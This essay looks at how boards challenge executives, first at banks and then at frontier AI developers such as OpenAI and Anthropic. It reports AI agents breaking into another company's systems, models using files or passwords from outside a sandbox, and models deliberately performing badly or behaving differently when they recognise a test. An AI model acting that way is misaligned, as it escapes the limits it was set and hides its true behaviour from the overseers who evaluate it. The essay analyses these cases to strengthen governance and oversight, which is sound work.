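If sincere dissenters are rare or afraid, a board could appoint someone to dissent. The UK's governance guidance suggests a devil's advocate for significant decisions. Bukrinsky, a board adviser writing in 2026 for the American directors' association, recommends the "10th Man Rule", under which directors take turns testing settled assumptions. Rotation helps because directors can hardly shun a colleague for doing a job they will soon have to do themselves.

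Charles Schwenk pooled laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. Participants typically made a business decision or forecast with the help of an expert's recommendation, and some also received a devil's advocate's critique of its assumptions. Those who received the critique made better decisions, on average, than those who had only the expert's advice. The results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which participants receive a complete alternative plan based on opposite assumptions.

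In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an assigned critic is as good as a sincere one. People discussed a personal injury case with someone who took a minority position. In some groups that person seemed to believe it, while in others everyone knew the person was playing devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led to more and better ideas. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had already considered the other side.

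The two findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a real dissenter. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested both kinds of dissent in the same study, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members genuinely disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their favourite option. Appointing a devil's advocate also reduced this tendency, but by less.

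That experiment is reassuring because it used managers, whereas most of the others used students. But even groups of managers in a laboratory differ from boards. The participants were usually strangers of equal status who would never meet again. Nobody's job depended on the decision, and nobody in the room had spent months working on the proposal. Participants who dissented risked little more than an awkward hour, while a director who dissents may damage a relationship that could last nine years. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how dissent affects people's thinking than of how easily a board can get its members to dissent.

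Experiments with students may also underestimate how useful assigned critics are on boards, because a director given the role may already have a real doubt and want an excuse to raise it, while a student has none. A board could also collect sincere doubts directly, and Westphal suggests that members write down a strategy's pros and cons anonymously for the leader to read out. Members then don't have to feign disagreement, and they avoid most of the social risk of dissent. With this method, Mary Seawell would have learned in the first month that she was not alone in her doubts.

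### The costs of challenge

Challenge takes time. On one Israeli board, the chief executive asked for approval of an expensive early retirement plan, and the directors refused to decide until they knew who would qualify and whom the company would hire instead. They approved the plan at the next meeting. Another board approved a similar plan almost at once, based on a single cost figure whose assumptions the chief executive did not explain. Waiting for one more meeting seems to have done the first company little harm, but the same delay would have been much more harmful to a bank that needed to raise capital during a panic.

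Delay is harder to defend when directors use it to avoid a decision. One Israeli company's accounts depended heavily on which of two sets of assumptions it used. The directors refused to choose and told the people involved to agree among themselves. The dispute went on for months until the board had to take a side.

Challenge can also make people less willing to work together. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with groups that tried to reach a consensus. The groups that used the structured methods made better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to stay in the group. A board works with the same executives for years, so it may lose some of the benefit of a better decision if the people who must carry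 it out resent how it was made.

Executives who feel attacked may respond by telling the board less, as the model of friendly boards predicts. Answering questions asked only for the record also uses up hours that managers need for more serious problems.

### Choosing and training people to challenge

Gill and Sher wanted banks to assess directors' behaviour with interviews and psychological tests before appointing them. Many studies have measured how well such methods predict performance in ordinary jobs. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues corrected earlier summaries of this research, which had often exaggerated the results. The table shows some of the average correlations they reported between selection methods and job performance.

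| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Personality test of conscientiousness | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. If scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores in the top half on a structured interview has about a 64% chance of outperforming the typical candidate. The chance is 56% for an unstructured interview and 52% for years of experience, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

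In these figures, tests of job knowledge predict success about as well as structured interviews, which often measure some knowledge too, and both do far better than a personality test. The figures therefore do not support the claim that behaviour predicts success much better than knowledge. They also do not support choosing directors by their years in the industry.

However, very little of this research was on company directors. Most of it compared employees' scores with their supervisors' ratings, and a non-executive has no supervisor. The chair or the chief executive could rate directors instead, but might give the highest ratings to those who cause the least trouble. Candidates for large boards have also usually succeeded in several demanding jobs, so the differences between them may be too small for a test to detect.

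Readiness to challenge also differs from good performance in general. In a 2001 laboratory study, Jeffrey LePine and Linn Van Dyne found that agreeable people cooperated more but were less likely to speak up with suggestions for change. A board that used personality tests to select agreeable directors could therefore face less challenge than one that used no tests.

Interviewers might use a structured interview to ask each candidate about the last time they opposed a chief executive, including what had made them suspicious, what they said and what happened next. They could then check the story with someone who was there. This would show both whether the candidate had recognised a flaw and whether they had raised it. But a candidate can rehearse one good story, and the Chinese evidence suggests that someone who spoke up under one chair may be silent under another.

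Training has a similar problem. In a Hoover Institution (2025) survey, 89% of directors who used a coach were satisfied with the advice, but only 22% asked fellow board members for feedback to use in the coaching. Most coaches therefore had to rely on directors' own accounts of how they behaved, and a director who talks over colleagues or never asks a second question may not be aware of it.

Airlines have much more experience of teaching people to speak up, because crashes have happened after junior pilots failed to press a concern with the captain. In 2006, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed studies of this training, known as crew resource management. Trainees generally liked it, but evidence that it changed what they knew and did was mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether it made organisations safer. Directors also lack the simulators, standard procedures and clear idea of what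 counts as an emergency that pilots have when they practise.

Training chairs may be more useful than training the other directors to be brave. A chair can learn specific habits, such as asking each director for a view, speaking last and calling on someone who has gone quiet, and an observer can easily check whether the chair has kept them up. The filmed meetings suggest that these habits help. To test this properly, researchers could train a randomly chosen half of a large group of chairs and see whether their boards then changed more of the proposals that later turned out to need changing than the other boards did.

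## Whether the lesson from banks applies to AI developers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from banks and other established companies. There is much less evidence about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so applying the lesson to them requires an analogy. Some people in the industry already make one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed that every frontier AI developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

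The analogy assumes that banks and AI developers both can badly harm people outside the company, can change substantially between board meetings, and have confident executives with a run of recent success. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker argued that bank boards need more industry expertise than other boards because of the potential harm and the speed of change, and more challenge because bank executives are confident after recent success.

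### Harm to outsiders

AI developers meet the first premise at least as clearly as banks do. In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of another company's systems. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei sells this technology and has some reason to make it sound powerful, although he argued in the same essay for slowing it down.

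Another difference is that central banks can lend freely in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent tool if a badly behaved AI system spreads (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). Other dangerous industries became safer partly by learning from accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that this may not work for AI because some possible harms are irreversible. An inquiry like those into RBS and HBOS might then come too late to be useful, so directors' questions before a decision matter more than they do at a bank.

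### Change between board meetings

Jørgensen (2026) notes in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that directors work part-time, meet periodically and depend on the information managers present. Credit booms and busts play out over years, but Mehta estimates that the equivalent cycle in AI capabilities takes weeks to quarters. Amodei thinks progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI does more of the work of building its successors.

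The OpenAI incident shows how this could leave a board unaware of a problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board could easily have met in between and heard nothing alarming.

Banks can collapse quickly too, as Silicon Valley Bank did. But that bank had been breaking its own limits on interest rate risk on and off for years, so its directors could have asked about it at dozens of meetings. An AI developer's directors may get only one or two chances to ask about a model before the company starts using it to build the next one.

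Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Taking longer doesn't necessarily make a check better, but any director could ask for these figures. A director could also ask for a rule on what the company must finish checking before it moves on.

### Executives with a record of success

The third premise is harder to test. The success is real, but it is much less clear whether it has made AI executives less tolerant of challenge, because outsiders rarely see them with their boards. As evidence of the success, Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a claimed potential market of $30 trillion.

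They also differ from the bankers of 2007 in warning publicly that their own industry could cause a catastrophe. These warnings should make it easier for a director to raise the subject, but they could also persuade directors that someone so worried must already have the danger under control. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine, and a board has similar reasons to ask its own questions even when its chief executive is concerned.

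### What directors can measure

A bank's directors can see whether its capital ratio has fallen since last quarter, compare it with other banks' ratios, and ask how much similar loans lost in past recessions. AI developers' directors have no measures as well established. Mehta notes that a model's capability does not appear on a balance sheet where auditors can check the figures. Banks needed decades of regulatory reporting before anyone could measure how they endangered one another.

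AI developers instead have safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on plans for finding dangers not already on their lists.

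The researchers judged what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. Still, a board will struggle to hold managers to an undefined limit.

Bank measures are less reliable than this comparison suggests, since UBS took false reassurance from value at risk. Mehta adds that banks make their assets look safer by choosing favourable assumptions for their own models. The latest international rules therefore set a floor, so if the standard method gives a bank £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank cannot use its own model to report less than £72.5 billion.

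Mehta proposes some comparable measures for AI. One counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, and weights them like this:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access

Testers who can examine the model's internals get an access weight of 1.0, while those who can only send it requests and read the replies get 0.2. These weights are placeholders, but they illustrate why comparing total hours can mislead. If all the testers are fully independent, 2,000 hours of sending requests count as 400 and 500 hours with full access count as 500, so a director who asked only how long the testing took would choose the weaker test.

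### Who else can object

Government examiners, as well as directors, can stop a bank. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, says that examiners inside large American banks can order the banks to stop an activity, limit their growth, force a change of managers or, in extreme cases, close them. The evaluators Amodei proposed could investigate and report, but could not stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill also concedes that bank examiners failed to prevent major collapses and have often been criticized for being too close to the banks. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report.

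Laws on AI developers' safety frameworks are recent. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, but this is a small sum for companies of this size.

AI developers also seem to have fewer employees whose job is to report bad news. Walker wanted every bank to have a powerful chief risk officer. In the 12 frameworks, the median score for having a similar executive was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

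When a bank director loses an argument, an examiner may later make the same point with more force. A director of an AI developer has less reason to expect this, so challenge within the board matters more. Managers can also ignore that challenge more easily, because someone outside the company is less likely to take up the objection.

### The shortage of experts without ties

Walker thought banks could find expert directors among retired bank executives. AI is a younger field, and Rosenbacke and colleagues write that people who can check developers' work "have often worked for a laboratory, or will". The possibility of a future job could make a director reluctant to offend the industry, but the UK Code's list of ties does not include it.

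Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, illustrates the difficulty. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to "provide expertise" on a committee that oversees safety. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano helped develop a key method of training language models at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. Much of the knowledge that makes such a director useful comes from the work that tied him to the company.

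This makes Walker's willingness to trade formal independence for expertise riskier. Suppose a company chooses three experts without considering their ties to the industry. If half of all qualified people have such ties, the chance that all three experts do is 12.5%. If nine in ten have them, the chance is 73%. These proportions are invented, but they show how a trade that looks reasonable for one seat could leave a board with no independent expert.

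An AI researcher's ties to the industry may also be stronger than a retired banker's. A former Barclays executive on another bank's board might have had little to gain from that bank's growth, whereas an AI researcher may own shares in a developer, depend on one for research funding and have close friends at several others.

Outside advisers do not fully solve the problem, because they come from the same small group of people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and not to own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The company has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and argues that such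 staff would probably fail the independence test for an accountant. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, and people can criticise a company even if they know its employees, but a board would have trouble finding a fully detached second opinion.

Money also ties evaluators to developers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to develop a supply of qualified evaluators, with standards, funding and access to models. Until that happens, boards will have to choose from the people available.

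One option is to recruit from other fields. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports one such appointment to the body that controls Anthropic's board. A physicist can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and may have no stake in the industry. But someone new to AI may not know the particular ways tests of AI models go wrong.

### Executives who know more than the board

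Neither of HBOS's chief executives had a background in lending, so one experienced lender on the board might have known more about credit than either. AI developers' boards can seldom expect to have a director who knows more about AI than the chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes joining the field in 2014 and working on its risks as early as 2016. A new director cannot easily catch up, since the 36 days a year that Walker suggested for some bank directors come to less than 300 hours and must cover all of a director's work.

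Expert executives can help a board because they may notice a danger before anyone else and can explain it. But directors are more likely to defer to them. Some people at RBS found it hard to raise a general concern with Sir Fred Goodwin because of his grasp of detail, and a leading AI researcher could have the same effect without meaning to.

The chief executive's expertise weakens the case for relying on directors' own knowledge, because even a well-informed director may know less. It also means a director needs more confidence to ask a simple question. But it does not remove the commercial pressure to release a model, and a director can ask about that pressure without knowing any machine learning.

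### When it helps to ask what is unknown

General questions may be more useful at an AI developer than they were at a bank in 2006. Almost every specialist then would have told a director that AAA mortgage securities were safe, but AI experts disagree in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Others in the industry think companies should focus on good engineering instead of slowing down. A director with no technical training can invite people from both sides, ask what evidence would change their minds, and notice when managers present only one view.

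A generalist could also see many of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. A director can ask how much risk the company is willing to accept and how it would discover a danger not on its list. Most of the 12 companies' published frameworks contained no good answer to either question.

Other questions require more knowledge. Suppose managers report that a new model failed every test of its ability to carry out a serious cyberattack. The model might still be capable of one. Mehta cites evidence that some models deliberately perform badly when they recognise a test. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, leads a team that has tested developers' unreleased models. In the article on 凤凰网, he warns that a major risk might appear only under a combination of conditions that testers never tried. A director who knew this could ask whether the model had the same tools in the test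 as it will have in use, and how the testers would know if it was holding back.

A generalist who asks what is unknown may also get an answer too long to use. Managers could truthfully list 40 open questions, leaving the director unable to tell which of them should delay a release. HBOS's directors had a similar problem with a monthly report full of red warnings. The generalist could ask managers to rank the unknowns, but those managers may want to go ahead with the release.

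Inviting both sides of a dispute has the same weakness. If the directors cannot follow the technical argument, they will probably believe whomever they already trust, who may well be the chief executive. A board therefore needs at least some members who can judge the answers, even if others ask most of the questions.

### Advice for companies that use AI

Most published advice on directors and AI is for companies that use it, such as a retailer that buys a customer service system. It generally favours basic knowledge and good questions over specialist directors. Corporate Board Member's *5 Reasons Your Board Doesn’t Need An AI Specialist* recommends that directors know enough about AI to question managers' assumptions, and says they can learn this from workshops and outside advisers. The consultancy BCG thinks boards do not need to become fluent in AI but should press managers on what works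 today, what is experimental and what remains uncertain.

*Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers who advise companies, makes the most careful case for caution about appointing an AI expert to a board. It argues that few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualifications to direct a public company. AI experts have often worked in the technology industry for a long time and may have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies. Other directors may defer to the expert, which would reduce constructive challenge, and may stop learning about AI themselves. The paper still recommends that a company appoint an expert if it finds a good one.

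This advice does not transfer well to developers. Gesser and colleagues say AI is fundamental enough to require an expert director at only a very small percentage of companies, but a company whose whole business is building AI must be one of them. They also note that Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and carefully chosen experts. A retailer's chief technology officer can help the board judge a supplier's claims, but a developer's may have helped build the model that the board is supposed to question.

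### Advice for companies that build AI

Fewer people have written about what the directors of AI developers need, and they emphasise different things. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs*, a 2024 research agenda, stresses independent challenge because AI could affect society so much, research is moving so fast and the field is so immature. Walker gave some of the same reasons for wanting more expertise on bank boards. The agenda's emphasis makes sense if nobody has settled knowledge to offer, but to challenge executives, a board still needs someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

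In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of the five people who can appoint most of Anthropic's directors "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Research on selecting people supports calling it a gamble, because personality tests and ordinary interviews predict performance poorly. In the same article, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, worries that directors who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its commercial company could be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Technical knowledge would not prevent this, and might make the profits look more certain.

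Christiano offers expertise to a board, and Anthropic wants its evaluators to have both expertise and independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who do not choose between knowledge and character, argue that people can control AI development only if they have information, authority, independence and enough time, and must answer to someone if they fail to act.

They also want developers to publish how many important decisions somebody challenged and how many changed as a result. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea. Developers could also inflate the figures with trivial objections. But if developers also recorded who objected and what that person knew about AI, researchers could start to compare how often experts and generalists change a decision.

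## Challenge on the boards of AI developers

Counting how often directors at an AI developer change a decision makes sense only if they have a chance to intervene. At most leading developers, managers decide whether to release a model. Directors can ask about the decision, sometimes delay or reverse it, and as a last resort replace the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but the company reinstated him within five days.

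### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

In November 2023, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI. Three of the directors were executives: Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president and chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

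Toner gave examples in a podcast interview the following May. She said the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes one such occasion. Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

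To ask for that proof, Toner needed to know that the panel existed and that its approval mattered, but she did not need to understand machine learning. Hagey also reports that a director learned from an employee, not from Altman, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Directors probably would not have discovered this by asking questions in the boardroom.

Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions against the evidence because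 OpenAI did not publish the full report.

Some of the people involved later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In October 2025 Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of it with the other people it concerned. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified at the trial in 2026 that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but his case was about OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told the board.

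### Why the decision did not last

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. They gave the staff and the public almost no explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

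If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work at a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission. People who are supposed to guard a company's purpose may harm both its investors and that purpose. Fortune describes a paper that calls this kind of danger the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission.

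OpenAI's directors might have kept more support if they had explained their reasons or had a successor whom the staff would accept. They could also have used a narrower power, such as delaying the release of one model, which would have threatened employees' jobs and savings much less than removing the chief executive. OpenAI later gave some of its directors a way to delay releases.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

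The new arrangement was weak at first. The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI (2024) set up in May 2024 could only make recommendations to the board, and Altman sat on the committee. He left it that September, and the committee gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe.

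In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose the change. The safety and security committee stayed with the nonprofit, which still controls the company. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its directors can therefore intervene without proving that managers have broken a rule, which helps when the evidence is ambiguous.

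The committee depends heavily on managers for information. OpenAI says its leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. According to Stelling and colleagues, employees first compile the test results in a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the leaders. The leaders can also decide without the group. The board may reverse a decision, and the committee may demand reports and information, but directors must first realise that something is missing.

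In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security months before its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A committee that hears mainly from those executives might not learn of the employees' concerns in time. Regular private meetings with the people who run the tests would reduce this risk.

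Outsiders cannot easily judge how the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until safeguards were in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. As with other boards, a lack of public objections does not show that directors never object.

### Anthropic's board and its Trust

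Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees, and says the arrangements are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its planned stock market listing. The Trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain important board actions, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains.

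The Trust can therefore influence a release only indirectly. If the trustees thought a model was dangerous and the directors disagreed, the trustees could replace some of the directors, and the new board could then overrule the chief executive. That could easily take longer than the few weeks between the final tests of a model and its release.

The directors whom the Trust elects may not be able to win a vote either. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists seven board seats as of early October 2026. The Trust had filled three of its four seats, and shareholders had elected the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the Trust's three directors opposed a release and the other three supported it, the chief executive would break the tie. If the fourth seat were filled, the Trust's directors could win by four votes to three.

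Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. The UK Code would expect a chair to be independent on appointment. Directors who want to question the chief executive have no independent chair to help them, although the chair's position does not show that she discourages challenge.

Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, directors and trustees were to receive reports on what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked. The Trust was to receive them before deployment, with feedback from inside and outside the company. The chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy, removed its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough, and published its reasons at length. A director who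 wants a pause can no longer cite that promise and has to argue that a pause is right in the particular case.

After the listing, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the Trust. This protects the company if the trustees behave badly, but it also gives the people closest to the business a formal way to override those who oversee them, as OpenAI's staff did to their board by threatening to leave.

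### What twelve developers have promised

Most other developers say less about their boards. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks in a paper that first appeared in December 2025. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion and gave equal weight to identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

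| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Board-level risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 10% or less |
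| Magic | 11% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% or less |

The researchers found board-level risk committee oversight at only three of the companies. Even that count is generous because it includes Anthropic, which they note has no designated risk committee. They gave Anthropic partial credit because its board approves the policy and receives reports.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises that its board or risk management committee will make the final decision. On paper, this is a stronger power than that of OpenAI's directors, who review managers' decisions. But Naver scored only 7% on both identifying and analysing risks, and 10% on reporting them to senior managers and the board. Its directors may therefore know little about the risks when they make that decision.

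Amazon's framework shows how information can fail to reach the board. If a model exceeds a critical threshold, the testers report this to the senior vice president responsible for developing it, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", so an outsider cannot tell whether Alphabet, its parent company, expects its directors to consider a release.

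Even a well-informed director at Alphabet or Meta would struggle to force a decision. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, holds a majority at Meta. Directors can still persuade these men, but cannot expect other shareholders to outvote them.

The scores cover only written promises, so they may miss board committees that companies did not mention in their safety frameworks. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The findings on boards are easier to check than most of the scores, because readers can see whether a framework describes a committee and its powers.

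The scores are also going out of date, because the White House accord that six developers signed in September 2026 calls for a board-level committee at each company. Of those six, only OpenAI scored above 25% for having one.

### Two questions about Claude Mythos 5.2

A director with these powers might use them to question a recent release. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. The model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models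 that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a director has to decide whether to support the release. This example is hypothetical, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what its directors asked.

Any director could ask what result would have changed the rating, and who disagreed with it. If managers cannot name a result that would have raised the rating to moderate, the rating probably depended little on the tests. If they can, the director learns how close the model came to that result. The director can also talk to whoever disagreed without the chief executive present, and that person may know about a problem that is understated in the board papers.

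A reassuring answer could still mislead directors. Managers might say that they would have changed the rating if the model had broken out in more than 10% of scenarios. The result was 3.1%, so a director who knows nothing about testing would probably be satisfied. But the 10% limit is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

A director who knew that models can behave differently when they suspect a test would ask whether the model's conduct had improved or the model had become better at recognising tests. One way to investigate is to separate the scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion from those in which it did not. The table shows two invented sets of results, each from 1,000 scenarios. In both, the model breaks out 31 times (3.1%).

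| | Suspicion voiced (900 scenarios) | No suspicion voiced (100 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct has probably improved | 27 breakouts (3%) | 4 breakouts (4%) |
| The model may be behaving well because it suspects a test | 1 breakout (0.1%) | 30 breakouts (30%) |

In the second case, the model does not do much better than Mythos 5's 39% when it does not mention a test, so "low" would be hard to defend. The overall figure does not show the difference.

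The published results are somewhat reassuring. Opus 5.5 broke out about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 but said less often that it suspected a test, so suspicion may not explain the low rate. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and the two models may differ in other ways.

There may also be too few scenarios in which the model does not suspect a test to make a comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, only 40 of 1,000 scenarios would be ones in which the model did not raise the possibility, and a single breakout among them would change their breakout rate by 2.5 percentage points. An expert director could ask for more realistic tests, or for tests in which researchers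 suppress the model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation.

The general question could lead to the technical one if the person who disagreed was worried about recognition and said so. A board without an expert would then depend on that person being willing to speak and able to explain. An expert director could raise the issue even if nobody inside the company had objected, but Anthropic might truthfully answer that it cannot tell. The board would then have to choose between delaying the release, restricting who can use the model, and releasing it with closer monitoring.

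### What auditors and safety teams could add

Directors may soon get help with such questions. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House. Duball describes its four parts: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to oversee those controls, outside assessment, and an independent board-level committee that reviews progress reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it.

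In early December the companies agreed on dates, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

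An internal safety team could give directors someone to question besides the people who want to release the model. In the Mythos example, its members could supply the results broken down by suspicion and explain what they still want to test. Bad news is more likely to reach directors if the head of the team has the protections Walker wanted for chief risk officers, such as direct access to the board committee. A team that reports only to the chief executive would add little to what directors already hear.

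An outside auditor could check claims that directors have no time to verify. Toner found the missing approvals at OpenAI by asking for proof herself, but an auditor could check every approval given in a year. The auditor could also confirm that testers ran the tests they described, that they tested the model the company released, and that the board received every unfavourable result.

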